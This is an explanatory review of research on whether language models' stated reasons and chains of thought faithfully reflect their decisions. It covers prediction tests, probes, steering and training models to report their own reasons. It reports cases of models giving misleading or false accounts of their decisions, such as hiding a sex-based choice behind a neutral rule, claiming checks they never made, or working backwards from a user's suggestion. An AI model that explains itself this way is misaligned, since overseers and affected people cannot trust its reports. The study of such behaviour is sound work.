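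Every model's explanations helped on average, with gains between 11 and 37 per cent. Very small models did badly, but size made little difference among the rest. A version of Gemma 3 with only 4 billion weights had the highest gain, and letting models reason for longer made little or no difference. The subject mattered more, with an average gain across the models of 42.8 per cent for diabetes and 6.0 per cent for the driving dilemmas, where explanations from some of the smaller models did more harm than good.

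This is good evidence that a simplified account can explain a system's decisions. Zerilli asked that an explanation predict those decisions much better than chance, including on new cases, and Sullivan objected that nobody had shown that such accounts do what their defenders hope. In this test, the explanations reduced prediction errors by up to about a third.

For between 5 and 15 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "highly misleading", which is a little too strong because they include any cases in which the predictors would have been wrong anyway.

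### The driving dilemma

In one of the misleading cases, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. It can continue into a barrier, killing the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. The men and women have the same occupations. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that keeping to the current path is "generally preferred over swerving" into a crossing. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill four women and swerving would kill four men, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices, after citing a principle of "not taking active measures" to harm others.

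The rule against swerving into pedestrians cannot justify both choices, though someone who wanted only a justification might accept the first answer because the rule is respectable. A person who broke it so quickly would have to explain why. Both models spared the women each time, but neither gave that as a reason. Each model answered each version only once, and the researchers picked this case as an illustration, so chance may have played a part.

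Other misleading explanations left something out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a White executive who had never married earned more than 50,000 dollars, citing mainly her occupation. Its explanation also discussed the pay gap between men and women, but not race or marital status. It predicted the opposite for an otherwise identical executive who was Black and divorced. Since the researchers changed race and marital status at once, the case can't show which mattered. Across the income data, explanations were no more likely to mislead when race, sex or age changed, but they misled more often when education or occupation changed. This suggests that models mislead mainly because they have trouble describing how they use the most relevant features, rather than because they conceal prejudice.

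### Explanations by other models

An explanation might help a predictor just by listing sensible considerations, whichever model wrote it. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations gave a larger gain in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had joined within the past two years, while Claude stressed that her salary was low and her position junior for her age and degree. The researchers then described a similar employee with a higher degree and three to five years at the company. GPT-5.2 predicted that this second employee would stay, and Claude predicted that she would leave. All five predictors got both models' answers about her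 right when they had each model's own explanation, and both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage seems real but small compared with the total gain. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with other models'. Another model, given only the case and the answer, could therefore supply almost nine-tenths of the benefit, and the share was even higher in the other four families. Similarly, in Nisbett and Bellows's study, participants' reports of what had influenced them closely resembled outsiders' guesses.

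The remaining advantage need not come from access to the decision either. A network that gives weight to length of service when it judges an employee will probably do the same when it writes about her, even if it uses nothing left over from the judgement. Reasoning models could also draw on their chains of thought, although the Gemma models, which are not reasoning models, still had an advantage of 1.7 points. Even a small, consistent advantage counts against Sarkar's claim that a model's stated reasons have no special link to its answer.

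### Whether leaving out a cause is unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests treat incomplete accounts as unfaithful, though every short account is incomplete. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. When models could use more computation to answer, the share of chains of thought that mentioned the hint rose to as much as 90 per cent in some settings.

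They also found that a cue can change a model's answer by changing its written reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentions the cue. An applicant's address can affect a loan officer in the same way, by making the applicant's debts look worse to him.

This is a good objection to calling every omission a rationalisation, but it doesn't make the omissions in hint tests harmless. These tests count only cases in which the cue changed the answer, so the omitted cue was decisive. Barez and colleagues, citing Fleisher's defence of idealisation, ask only that an account include all the causally important factors, not every internal step.

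A model's stated reasoning can be false as well as incomplete. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a competition problem, which was to find every positive whole number n for which some positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ. The model showed that n = 1 works and tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer was correct, but the chain of thought contained no such examination.

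### Predicting without knowing the cause

An explanation can predict a model's answers well and still give the wrong cause. In the earlier example of a bank that refuses everyone from one district, a rule about heavy debts matched 96 of 100 decisions, although the model did not use debts. Only the four people from the district who did not have heavy debts would reveal the mistake, and a test using cases from the bank's records would seldom include them.

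Mayne and colleagues use real records because artificially changing a record can produce an impossible one. An earlier method they tried, which changed one feature at a time, generated a breast cancer patient in her thirties who had gone through the menopause at or after 40. But real records preserve the correlations that make a false cause look like a true one. The bank can avoid both problems by changing only the postcode, because a person with any income and any debts could live in either district.

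Some of the measured gain also comes from the predictors' weaknesses. Without explanations, they wrongly predicted that the answer would change in 17 to 39 per cent of the cases where it stayed the same. Explanations corrected much of this bias. They therefore helped the two initially most accurate predictors less, removing 23 or 24 per cent of their errors, compared with 33 to 36 per cent for the other three. A bank employee who already knew the model well might benefit even less.

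### Answers that change by chance

In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit language models, partly because a model can answer the same question differently on different runs. Suppose a bank's model approves a borderline application 60 per cent of the time and refuses it 40 per cent. A researcher runs the application once as it stands and once with a note suggesting refusal. Even if the note has no effect, the model will approve the first version and refuse the second in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24 per cent of trials. In those trials, the researcher would wrongly blame the model for failing to mention the note.

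Repeating each question helps show which mismatches are due to chance. When Arcuschin and colleagues collected many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates of unfaithful pairs, about 76 per cent of those pairs still counted as unfaithful. Mayne and colleagues estimated the highest gain possible for a predictor that always knew a model's most likely answer. For one Qwen model, this was 77.8 per cent, and the measured gain was 35.6 per cent. For one Gemma model, the figures were 91.0 and 34.9 per cent. Chance therefore accounts for about a third of the shortfall from 100 per cent in the Qwen model and about a seventh in the Gemma model.

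Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that trivial changes, such as removing a comma, can alter a model's answer. Repetition does not solve this problem. A cue might likewise change the answer merely by making the question look different. Researchers could check for this by adding an irrelevant sentence as long as the cue and counting how often the answer changes.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also criticise tests that delete words from the input, because a model may keep giving the same answer from general knowledge. They mention models that still classify a text as positive or negative after researchers remove every word that expresses a feeling. But they acknowledge that the test would have worked if a model had cited those words as its reason. Barez and colleagues identify a more serious problem with tests that delete or rewrite steps in a chain of thought. The edited text may be so unlike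 anything the model would write that researchers can learn little from its next answer about how it normally reasons.

Given these doubts, Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating a model's stated reasons as arguments for people to evaluate, much as Sarkar does. They also say that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. A doctor can follow both recommendations because she can check an argument about a diagnosis by examining the patient. The loan applicant has no similar way to check the model's reasons, so before she spends a year paying off her debts, someone at the bank needs to run her application several times with lower debts and several times with a different postcode to see whether either changes the decision.

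## What measurements inside models show about how they decide

Rerunning a loan application with different details shows which ones change the decision, but not whether the model had decided to refuse the loan before it began to write its reasons. Researchers look for signs of an early decision in the model's activations, the numbers its units produce as it reads a question and writes its chain of thought. They use a linear probe to predict the decision from the activations. They also use steering, which changes the activations, to see whether the decision changes.

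### Reading a decision and pushing it

Suppose a bank's model has read a loan file and is about to write the first word of its reasoning. Researchers record the activations of one layer at that moment as a list of numbers, x. They do the same for hundreds of other files, note which ones the model eventually refuses, and look for a list of weights, w, that makes

predicted probability of refusal = σ(w · x)

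high for the refused files and low for the others. To calculate w · x, they multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. If the formula also works on new files, the activations contained information about the decision before the model wrote any reasons.

Researchers often score a probe by its AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen refused file a higher probability of refusal than a randomly chosen approved one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

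A high score doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe detects. Researchers can test this by steering. They first subtract the model's average activations on approved files from its average activations on refused files. If a layer had only two units, with averages of (3, 1) for refusals and (1, 2) for approvals, the difference would be (2, −1). Adding this to the activations of a typical approved file, (1, 2), gives (3, 1), the average for refusals. If the model then refuses the file, that direction affects its decisions.

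### Deciding whether to call a tool

In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to two small open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models were given questions from two public collections, When2Call and BFCL, and had to choose between calling a tool (an outside program such as a search function) and replying without one.

Before the models wrote any reasoning, the best probes had AUCs above 0.90 for both models on both collections, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. The scores fell early in the reasoning, then rose to almost 1 by the end. A probe's prediction of the model's choice before the reasoning matched its prediction afterwards in more than 80 per cent of cases. In the rest, either the model changed its choice or the early prediction was wrong.

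The researchers then steered the models away from tool calls they would have made, and towards calls they would not have made, using 100 questions for each figure below. At the strongest setting, these shares of decisions changed:

| Model and questions | Reasoning written first? | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | Yes | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | No | 18% | 29% |
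| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | Yes | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | No | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | Yes | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | Yes | 58% | 79% |

As a control, they steered with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task. This changed no decisions, so the changes in the table were not just the effect of disturbing the network.

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The probe put the probability of a tool call at 0.16. Without steering, the model reasoned that it had no way to play music and told the user so. When the researchers steered it towards a tool call, it still noted that the request was about music, not volume, but then argued that the user might want the song, that the available tool was the volume control, and "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100". It then made the call, although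 this would not have played the song.

This argument is obviously bad, but others are harder to catch. When a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, a model normally used a search tool to find one. After the researchers steered it away from the tool, it instead produced a request for more details, on the grounds that the user had not named the state. This sounds like reasonable caution, and nothing in the text points to the researchers' intervention.

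Two other language models compared the reasoning with and without steering. Both gave the same classification to 58 of the tool calls that steering had induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and they classified 53 of these as cases where the model had invented facts or assumptions to support the call. When steering suppressed a call, the reasoning rarely contained inventions and more often showed long hesitation or went back and forth between the options.

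### How much steering proves

The Baby Shark argument is a rationalisation, since it gives a poor reason for a call that the added numbers had caused. These models can argue for a decision imposed on them, like the people who defended photographs they had not chosen. The experiment doesn't show how often the models rationalise when nobody interferes.

The interference was also very strong. In most of the experiments, the strongest setting added 12 times the difference between the average activations for calling and not calling a tool. In the two-unit example, this would turn (1, 2) into (25, −10), which is far from both averages. When the researchers added 4 times the difference, only 3 to 16 per cent of decisions changed in models that wrote reasoning first. (For GLM-Z1-9B on BFCL, where activations were much larger, they added 10 to 30 times the difference.)

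They also kept adding it while the model wrote its reasoning and its reply, so the changed decisions can't show that the activations before the reasoning were what mattered. Steering may have altered the reasoning, which then altered the decision. The results for Qwen3-4B fit this, because steering changed more decisions when the model wrote reasoning than when it answered directly. If the decision had already been fixed before the reasoning, writing the reasoning should have made little difference to how many decisions steering changed.

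### Answers that form early but can still change

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used probes to look for answers inside five small non-reasoning models immediately before the models wrote a chain of thought. The questions were yes-or-no, such as whether a sentence about a historical event contains an anachronism. The probes predicted the answers about anachronisms with AUCs of 0.988 to 1.000, but the AUCs for logic puzzles were only 0.688 to 0.878. Writing a chain of thought helped most on the puzzles, for instance raising the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B from 65.4 to 89.6 per cent. The probes probably did worse on the puzzles because the models had not yet worked out the answers.

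Cox and colleagues describe even the answers about anachronisms as "held defeasibly", meaning that they are open to revision. The models changed between 2 and 14 per cent of these answers when the researchers replaced the chain of thought with three dots, and between 52 and 78 per cent when they replaced it with an argument for the wrong answer. The models did not need the reasoning to reach an answer, but they often changed their answer when the reasoning contradicted it.

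Steering along the probe's direction changed more answers than steering in random directions of the same size. The models sometimes invented a premise to fit the new answer, such as that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball. Cox and colleagues take these inventions as a sign that steering redirected the models' reasoning and did not simply break it. This is only partly convincing, because in a sample of 200 wrong answers produced by steering, another language model judged that 47 followed from false premises, while 108 had false premises and did not follow from them.

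The results were much weaker for GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. Except on anachronisms, probes predicted its answers considerably less well than they predicted the other models' answers. Steering changed hardly any more answers than random directions did, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models depend more on what they write. Alternatively, the method may not suit this model, which uses only some of its parts to process each piece of text. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS 20B out of their steering experiments because they thought its design required a different technique.

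The probes may also be detecting something other than a decision. When Cox and colleagues checked which words a probe's direction made more likely, they tended to find general concepts such as "impossible" rather than answers such as "yes". The model may represent the event as impossible without storing a decision, and an observer could still infer the answer from that representation. Similarly, a probe for tool calls could score well by detecting that no available tool suits the request. A probe that predicted loan refusals might be detecting "heavy debts" or "poor district", which would show that the model had represented facts from the file but not that it had reached a decision.

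### Easy questions and hard ones

Reasoning models that write at length give researchers more chances to see when an answer forms. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed two large ones, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, through their chains of thought. At each point they tried to find the model's eventual answer by applying a probe, by cutting the reasoning short and making the model answer at once, and by asking another language model whether the text so far had indicated an answer.

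On exam questions that mostly test recall, the probe and the forced answer often revealed the model's eventual choice long before the text did. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave option B a probability above 90 per cent before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same.

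On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how fast the probe gained accuracy and how fast the reader of the text did. A value near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as it formed. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. The contrast between the two sets of questions was weaker for GPT-OSS 120B, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

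Some changes of mind in the text were probably real. On a question about the programming language Python, the probe at first predicted the answer that would be right in version 2. At step 38, DeepSeek-R1 began to consider version 3, which the question had specified, and both its text and the probe's reading switched to a different answer. On the recall questions, reconsiderations and sudden realisations were about half as common per step in responses where the probe's confidence was high throughout. But Boppana and colleagues found that the probe's reading sometimes changed before the text and sometimes after it.

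Other studies also found that much of the text made no difference to the answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, report that the probability of the final answer often jumps in a single step and then stays there while the reasoning continues. Stopping at the jump shortened the reasoning by up to 55 per cent and hardly affected performance.

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared the point at which nine models internally committed to the correct answer with the point at which that answer appeared in their text. The internal reading and the text agreed at 61.9 per cent of steps. Of the mismatches, 58.0 per cent occurred at steps where the internal reading had largely stopped changing, and replacing the text of such steps had almost no effect on accuracy. However, the researchers tracked only the probability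 of the correct answer, so their method would miss a model that settled early on a wrong one. They treated a model as committed once that probability passed 30 per cent.

### A decision that appears only at the end

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) found nearly the opposite of what the study of tool calls found. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to speak up in a group conversation or stay silent. Before the model began to reason, a probe predicted its decision with an AUC of 0.664, hardly better than the 0.631 of a predictor that used only the text of the conversation. The probe's AUC stayed near that level through most of the reasoning, then rose to 0.976 at the end.

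Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to decide without reasoning. A probe of that version scored 0.997 before the model wrote anything, compared with 0.621 from the text alone. The first probe is therefore less likely to have missed an early decision.

The high score at the end is harder to interpret, because a model may finish its reasoning with something like "so I should stay silent", and the probe may then be detecting that sentence rather than a decision that led to it. Mendi and Bent therefore also altered the reasoning. Cutting it short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral text of the same length changed even more of them. Much of the apparent effect of removing reasoning thus came from disrupting its format. When they kept the first half of the original reasoning, the decisions moved back towards those the model made with all of it, so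 the content had a modest influence. The conversations were synthetic, and the full set of probe tests covered only this model.

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B belong to the same family, so the task probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. A request and a list of tools often make it obvious whether a tool fits. Whether to interrupt a conversation is less obvious, and Qwen3-8B could barely do the task without reasoning, speaking up at 98.9 per cent of the moments when it should have stayed silent. Together with the results on logic puzzles and science questions, this suggests that models tend to settle easy questions before they write and work out harder ones as they write. If so, Mercier and Sperber's account, in which intuition comes first and reasons come later, fits models best on easy questions.

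A model deciding on a loan might reach its decision at once if the applicant has enormous debts, but only after writing several paragraphs if the case is borderline.

### The right answer by a different route

A model can also misdescribe how it reached an answer even when it hadn't settled on that answer beforehand. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an attempt to trace steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku by identifying patterns of activity that stand for recognisable concepts and following how they affect one another. When Claude added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the rough size of the total while a parallel path worked out its last digit, and combining the two gave 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1.

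Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to find its own way to add. The school method is a false account of how Claude added these two numbers, even though it fully justifies the answer and would let a listener predict every other sum that Claude gets right.

In another case, Claude had to find five times a cosine that it could not compute, and a user suggested that the result was 4. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it presented as the cosine. When they changed the suggested result, Claude's reasoning led to the new one. This is better evidence of rationalisation than the Baby Shark case because the cause was an ordinary remark in the conversation, not numbers added to the network.

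Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that people need hours to interpret the result for a few dozen words. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) points out that these analyses each cover a single pass through the network, in a model closed to outsiders. Such analyses are far from tracing a decision through several pages of reasoning about a loan.

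### Telling a late reason from a false one

Suppose a probe detects a refusal before the bank's model starts to reason, and the model then writes that the applicant's debts are too high. If her postcode had already determined the decision, the stated reason is a rationalisation. The reason is true if her debts had determined it, even though the model wrote it afterwards. It is also possible that the model was only likely to refuse when the probe was applied, and that the reasoning then determined the decision.

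Three experiments would help to separate these possibilities. Researchers could copy the activations from just before the reasoning into the model's run on an application that it normally approves, and then let it continue undisturbed. Unlike strong steering, this uses activations that the model really produced, and it adds nothing while the model writes its answer. They could also replace the model's reasoning with an equally fluent argument for approval, or halve the debts in the file and start again. In the clearest cases, the results would be:

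| What led to the refusal | Copy early activations into an approved case | Substitute an argument for approval | Halve the debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The postcode, before the reasoning | Refuses | Still refuses | Still refuses |
| The debts, before the reasoning | Refuses | Still refuses | Approves |
| The reasoning, after an early leaning | Depends on what the model then writes | Approves | Depends on how the debts affected the reasoning |

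Researchers would have to repeat each experiment because a model's answer can change by chance, and many real decisions would give mixed results. Copied activations may also fit badly with the rest of the new file, a milder form of the problem with steering.

When the model decides early, only halving the debts distinguishes a true reason from a rationalisation, and the bank can do that without looking inside the model. The other two experiments show whether the written reasoning affected the decision. That matters most to someone who reads the reasoning hoping to catch a bad refusal before the model makes it.

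## Whether a model can be trained to report its own reasons

A bank can rerun a refused application with lower debts, and again with a different postcode, to see which change affects the model's decision. A faithful explanation of the refusal would mention the factors that influenced it. The bank can use such tests to train the model to report its reasons, by measuring what influenced many decisions, asking the model to explain them, and rewarding explanations that agree with the measurements.

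A model could learn to give reports that agree with the measurements without gaining any access to how it makes its decisions. It might only learn general facts about itself, such as that postcodes often affect its decisions, which an outsider could learn too. Most research in this area tries to distinguish reports based on such general facts from reports that draw on whatever produced the decision.

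### Reporting weights learned from choices

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose according to set preferences, so that the researchers would know the correct explanations for the models' choices. The training data contained 50 choices by each of 100 invented agents. An agent called Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats, and one called Thor between refrigerators. Every option had five features, such as a flat's floor area and ceiling height, and each agent had a random weight between −100 and 100 for every feature. The agent multiplied each feature by its weight, added up the results and took the option with the higher total. The training data did not include the weights.

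The researchers then had the models make new choices, and estimated from these the weights the models were using. In separate conversations, they asked the models to state the weights. The correlation between stated and estimated weights was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, so the reports accounted for 25 to 29 per cent of the variation. Common sense about flats could not have helped the models, because the weights were random. Before this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01.

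Next, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for half of the agents and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, which means the reports accounted for about 55 per cent of the variation. This training also made the models at least somewhat better at reporting preferences they already had.

So a model can state, with moderate accuracy, facts about its choices that it has never read. How it does this is less clear. Training on Macbeth's choices may have taught the models both to choose like Macbeth and to describe his tastes. If so, their reports could be right without drawing on anything that happens while they choose. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect.

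### Privileged access

People know whether they are hungry without observing their own behaviour. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses this example to introduce privileged access, the philosophical term for the special relationship people have with their own mental states.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a model introspects only if it has privileged access to its own states. If an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, the man can correctly say that he has a fever, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore count a report as introspection only if the process behind it is more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

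A language model's temperature setting controls how randomly the software picks each fragment of text from the model's probabilities. Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, found that a Gemini model could sometimes correctly report whether its temperature was high or low. Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models to write a sentence and then report their own temperature. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. In a second test, models' reports of their own temperature were no more accurate than other models' reports of it, and no better than chance.

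This is good evidence against one supposed example of introspection, but weak evidence about reasons. The software applies the temperature after the network has calculated its probabilities, so the network has no record of the setting, whereas whatever made a network favour refusing a loan was inside it. Song and colleagues also didn't train the models for the task, and they note that others have found signs of privileged access after training. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have some privileged access to their own policies (how they tend to respond) even without special training, but that the ability doesn't readily carry over to other models or tasks.

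### Explaining oneself and explaining another model

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026; first published in November 2025) tests what it calls the privileged access hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the core hypotheses of research into how models work internally.

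Li and colleagues trained models to answer three kinds of question, and obtained the correct answers by experiment:

- What sort of text produces a given pattern of activations? The correct answer was the description that best fitted the texts in which the pattern appeared. A pattern that responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might stand for city names.
- How would the output change if activations from one sentence replaced those from another? The researchers made the swap, for instance from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of", and recorded whether the model still answered "France".
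- How would the answer to a multiple-choice question change without a hint such as "Hint: B"? The researchers removed the hint and asked again.

The researchers kept the model under study, called the target, fixed. They trained a copy of it and a different model to explain it. For the first question, the target was Llama-3.1-8B, and another language model scored the answers out of 100. For the other questions, the target was Qwen3-8B, and the scores are the percentages of answers that were exactly right.

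| Question | Copy of the target | Different model | Target without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a pattern represents | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Effect of swapping activations | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Effect of removing a hint | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

The copy always did better than the different model, but on the first question it had no advantage over closely related models. An earlier version of Llama scored 77.0. A much larger Llama, with 70 billion weights, scored only 63.9 at first, but 74.1 when the researchers began with a component they had already trained to translate between the two models' activations. Much of the copy's advantage therefore seems to come from having activations very similar in form to those of the model it was copied from.

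That can't explain the 25-point gap on hints, because the explaining models read only text in that test. The gap is also much larger than the advantage of a few points that models' own explanations had in prediction tests. The most likely reason is that a model can work out the answer it would give without the hint by answering the question again internally, and Qwen is better than Llama at producing Qwen's answers. A model that does this reruns the decision instead of recalling it. The bank's employee did the same with the postcode, so the applicant would have little reason to object.

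Training mattered more than the choice of model. Before training, Qwen predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6 per cent of cases, but removing it changed the answer in about half.

### When behaviour changes and the labels do not

Training also changes the model that learns to explain, so a bank could end up with accurate descriptions of a model that it no longer uses. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, investigated this by training Qwen3-8B on statements about how its original version had responded to a cue. They tried to keep its behaviour steady at the same time by minimising

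error in the explanations + λ × change in behaviour,

where λ is a number that sets how much the second part counts. The behaviour drifted anyway. That left some cases in which the original labels no longer described what the model did.

In these cases, the model's explanations matched its current behaviour 79 per cent of the time for hints in multiple-choice questions, 82 per cent for moral judgements of stories from Reddit, and 63 per cent for decisions to refuse a request, where the cue was a description of the user. Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. If the model had only learned to reproduce the labels, its explanations would have matched its old behaviour.

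They also checked whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the changed model's behaviour and explanations. This copy explained the changed model correctly 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 88 per cent for the changed model itself.

The model even explained behaviour it had learned without any explanations. The researchers taught it answers to nonsense questions, such as which "microphase label" belongs to a "sorvian crystal specimen". For 90.5 per cent of these questions, it then correctly described the effect of a hint.

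To look for a mechanism, Guo and colleagues copied activations between pairs of questions and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the trained model, compared with 0.20 in the original model. This suggests that training made the explanation depend on some of the same internal states as the answer. But when they compared the explanation with the model's answer without the hint, the effects were smaller, and the link appeared only when they copied in one direction.

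Nobody yet knows when coupling occurs. It disappeared when λ was zero, and the explanations then matched the old behaviour better. Guo and colleagues suspected that, for coupling to occur, the labels must match the model's current behaviour in about 70 per cent of cases. However, when they made the model learn in larger steps, its behaviour drifted further from the labels and the coupling grew stronger. Each model also learned about only one kind of cue, with fixed wording. One version's scores fell by between 5 and 7 percentage points on tests of arithmetic and truthfulness.

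### Rewarding models for naming the cause

The questions about hints named the cause to consider, whereas a loan applicant just asks why. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained models to give open-ended explanations. They inserted either a random word or a remark such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" into a question, and checked whether this changed the model's answer. The model then explained its answer, and earned a reward for mentioning an insertion that had changed the answer or for leaving out one that had not. Without the reward for leaving insertions out, a model could succeed by mentioning all of them.

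The score is the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. If 50 of 100 insertions change the answer, and a model mentions 40 of those and 10 of the other 50, the correlation is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A model that mentions every insertion, or none, scores 0.

| Model and insertion | Before training | After training | After training, other sets of questions |
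|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, remark | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, remark | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Llama3.1-8B, random word | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, random word | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

The improvement on familiar sets of questions was large, but with random words almost none of it carried over to other sets. Training on one kind of insertion also did little to improve results on the other kind. The most promising result was Llama's 0.178, but the paper's text and table differ on which kind of insertion that model was trained on.

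A more basic problem, which also affects keyword searches in hint tests, is that a model can mention something without giving it as a reason. In one question, Remy is giving directions in a hurry, and the model must say what Remy will want to do next. When the researchers inserted "tutorially" into one of the options, the model switched to the answer that Remy needed to make sure the directions were accurate. After training, one model explained that Remy would carry on "without worrying about making sure they are accurate or organized in a tutorially fashion". The explanation earned the full reward because it contained the inserted word, although it contradicts the model's answer and doesn't suggest that the word had any effect.

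Cheah and colleagues also measured each insertion's influence only once, on the original model, and they acknowledge that some of the improvement may have come from decisions drifting towards the old labels. In a separate experiment, they trained models to answer yes or no when asked if an insertion had changed their answer. These models learned to detect influences but still did not mention them in their explanations, so a bank would have to train for disclosure as well as detection.

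### Separate reports on honesty

OpenAI has tried rewarding disclosure separately from the answer. "Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions" (Joglekar et al., 2025) describes a model that answers and then writes a report on whether it followed its instructions. The reward for the report depends only on its honesty, and admitting a fault doesn't reduce the reward for the answer, so the model has less incentive to hide faults. A version of GPT-5 trained this way often admitted faults that its answer had concealed, and its reports became modestly more honest with training.

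These reports mainly cover whether a model broke a rule, not why it reached its decision. A report saying "I used the postcode, which my instructions forbid" would be very valuable to the loan applicant. But a model can be honest in this sense and still leave out the postcode if it has no evidence, when writing the report, that the postcode mattered.

### Which internal states a model can put into words

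In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which investigates what information a model can report. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how activations affect the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that the lens identifies the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize". Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of patterns the J-space.

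*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) locates the J-space in a band of intermediate layers, which would leave later layers free to turn its contents into words. Anthropic reports that concepts in the J-space can serve many purposes. Once "France" is active there, for example, Claude can name the country's capital, currency or continent. But Claude does most of its work outside the J-space, including producing grammatical sentences and recalling simple facts. When the researchers prevented it from using the J-space, it still conversed normally but lost its more advanced abilities.

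If this is right, training may not be able to teach a model to report all its reasons. If the concept of a poor district was active in the J-space when the bank's model refused the applicant, training might teach the model to report it. If the postcode acted only through processing outside the J-space, the model might have to guess at its reasons, like the shoppers who chose stockings by position. Claude's false account of how it adds would be consistent with this. Even if the model reported the concept, researchers would still have to change it to find out whether it had influenced the decision, as they would with a concept detected by a probe.

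### Who would accept such a report as an explanation

Suppose the bank's training works, and the internal state that makes the model refuse the applicant also makes it write "because of your postcode" afterwards. If researchers altered that state, both the decision and the report would change.

Sarkar's main objection, that self-explanations have no access to what produced the answer, would no longer apply. The report might not even be post hoc, since part of the process that made the decision would also have supplied the reason. Rudin could reply that one sentence is still a rough approximation of a huge network, and that a short list of rules would be safer if it worked equally well. Li and colleagues partly agree with her, because they want people to check such reports with more rigorous methods when the stakes are high.

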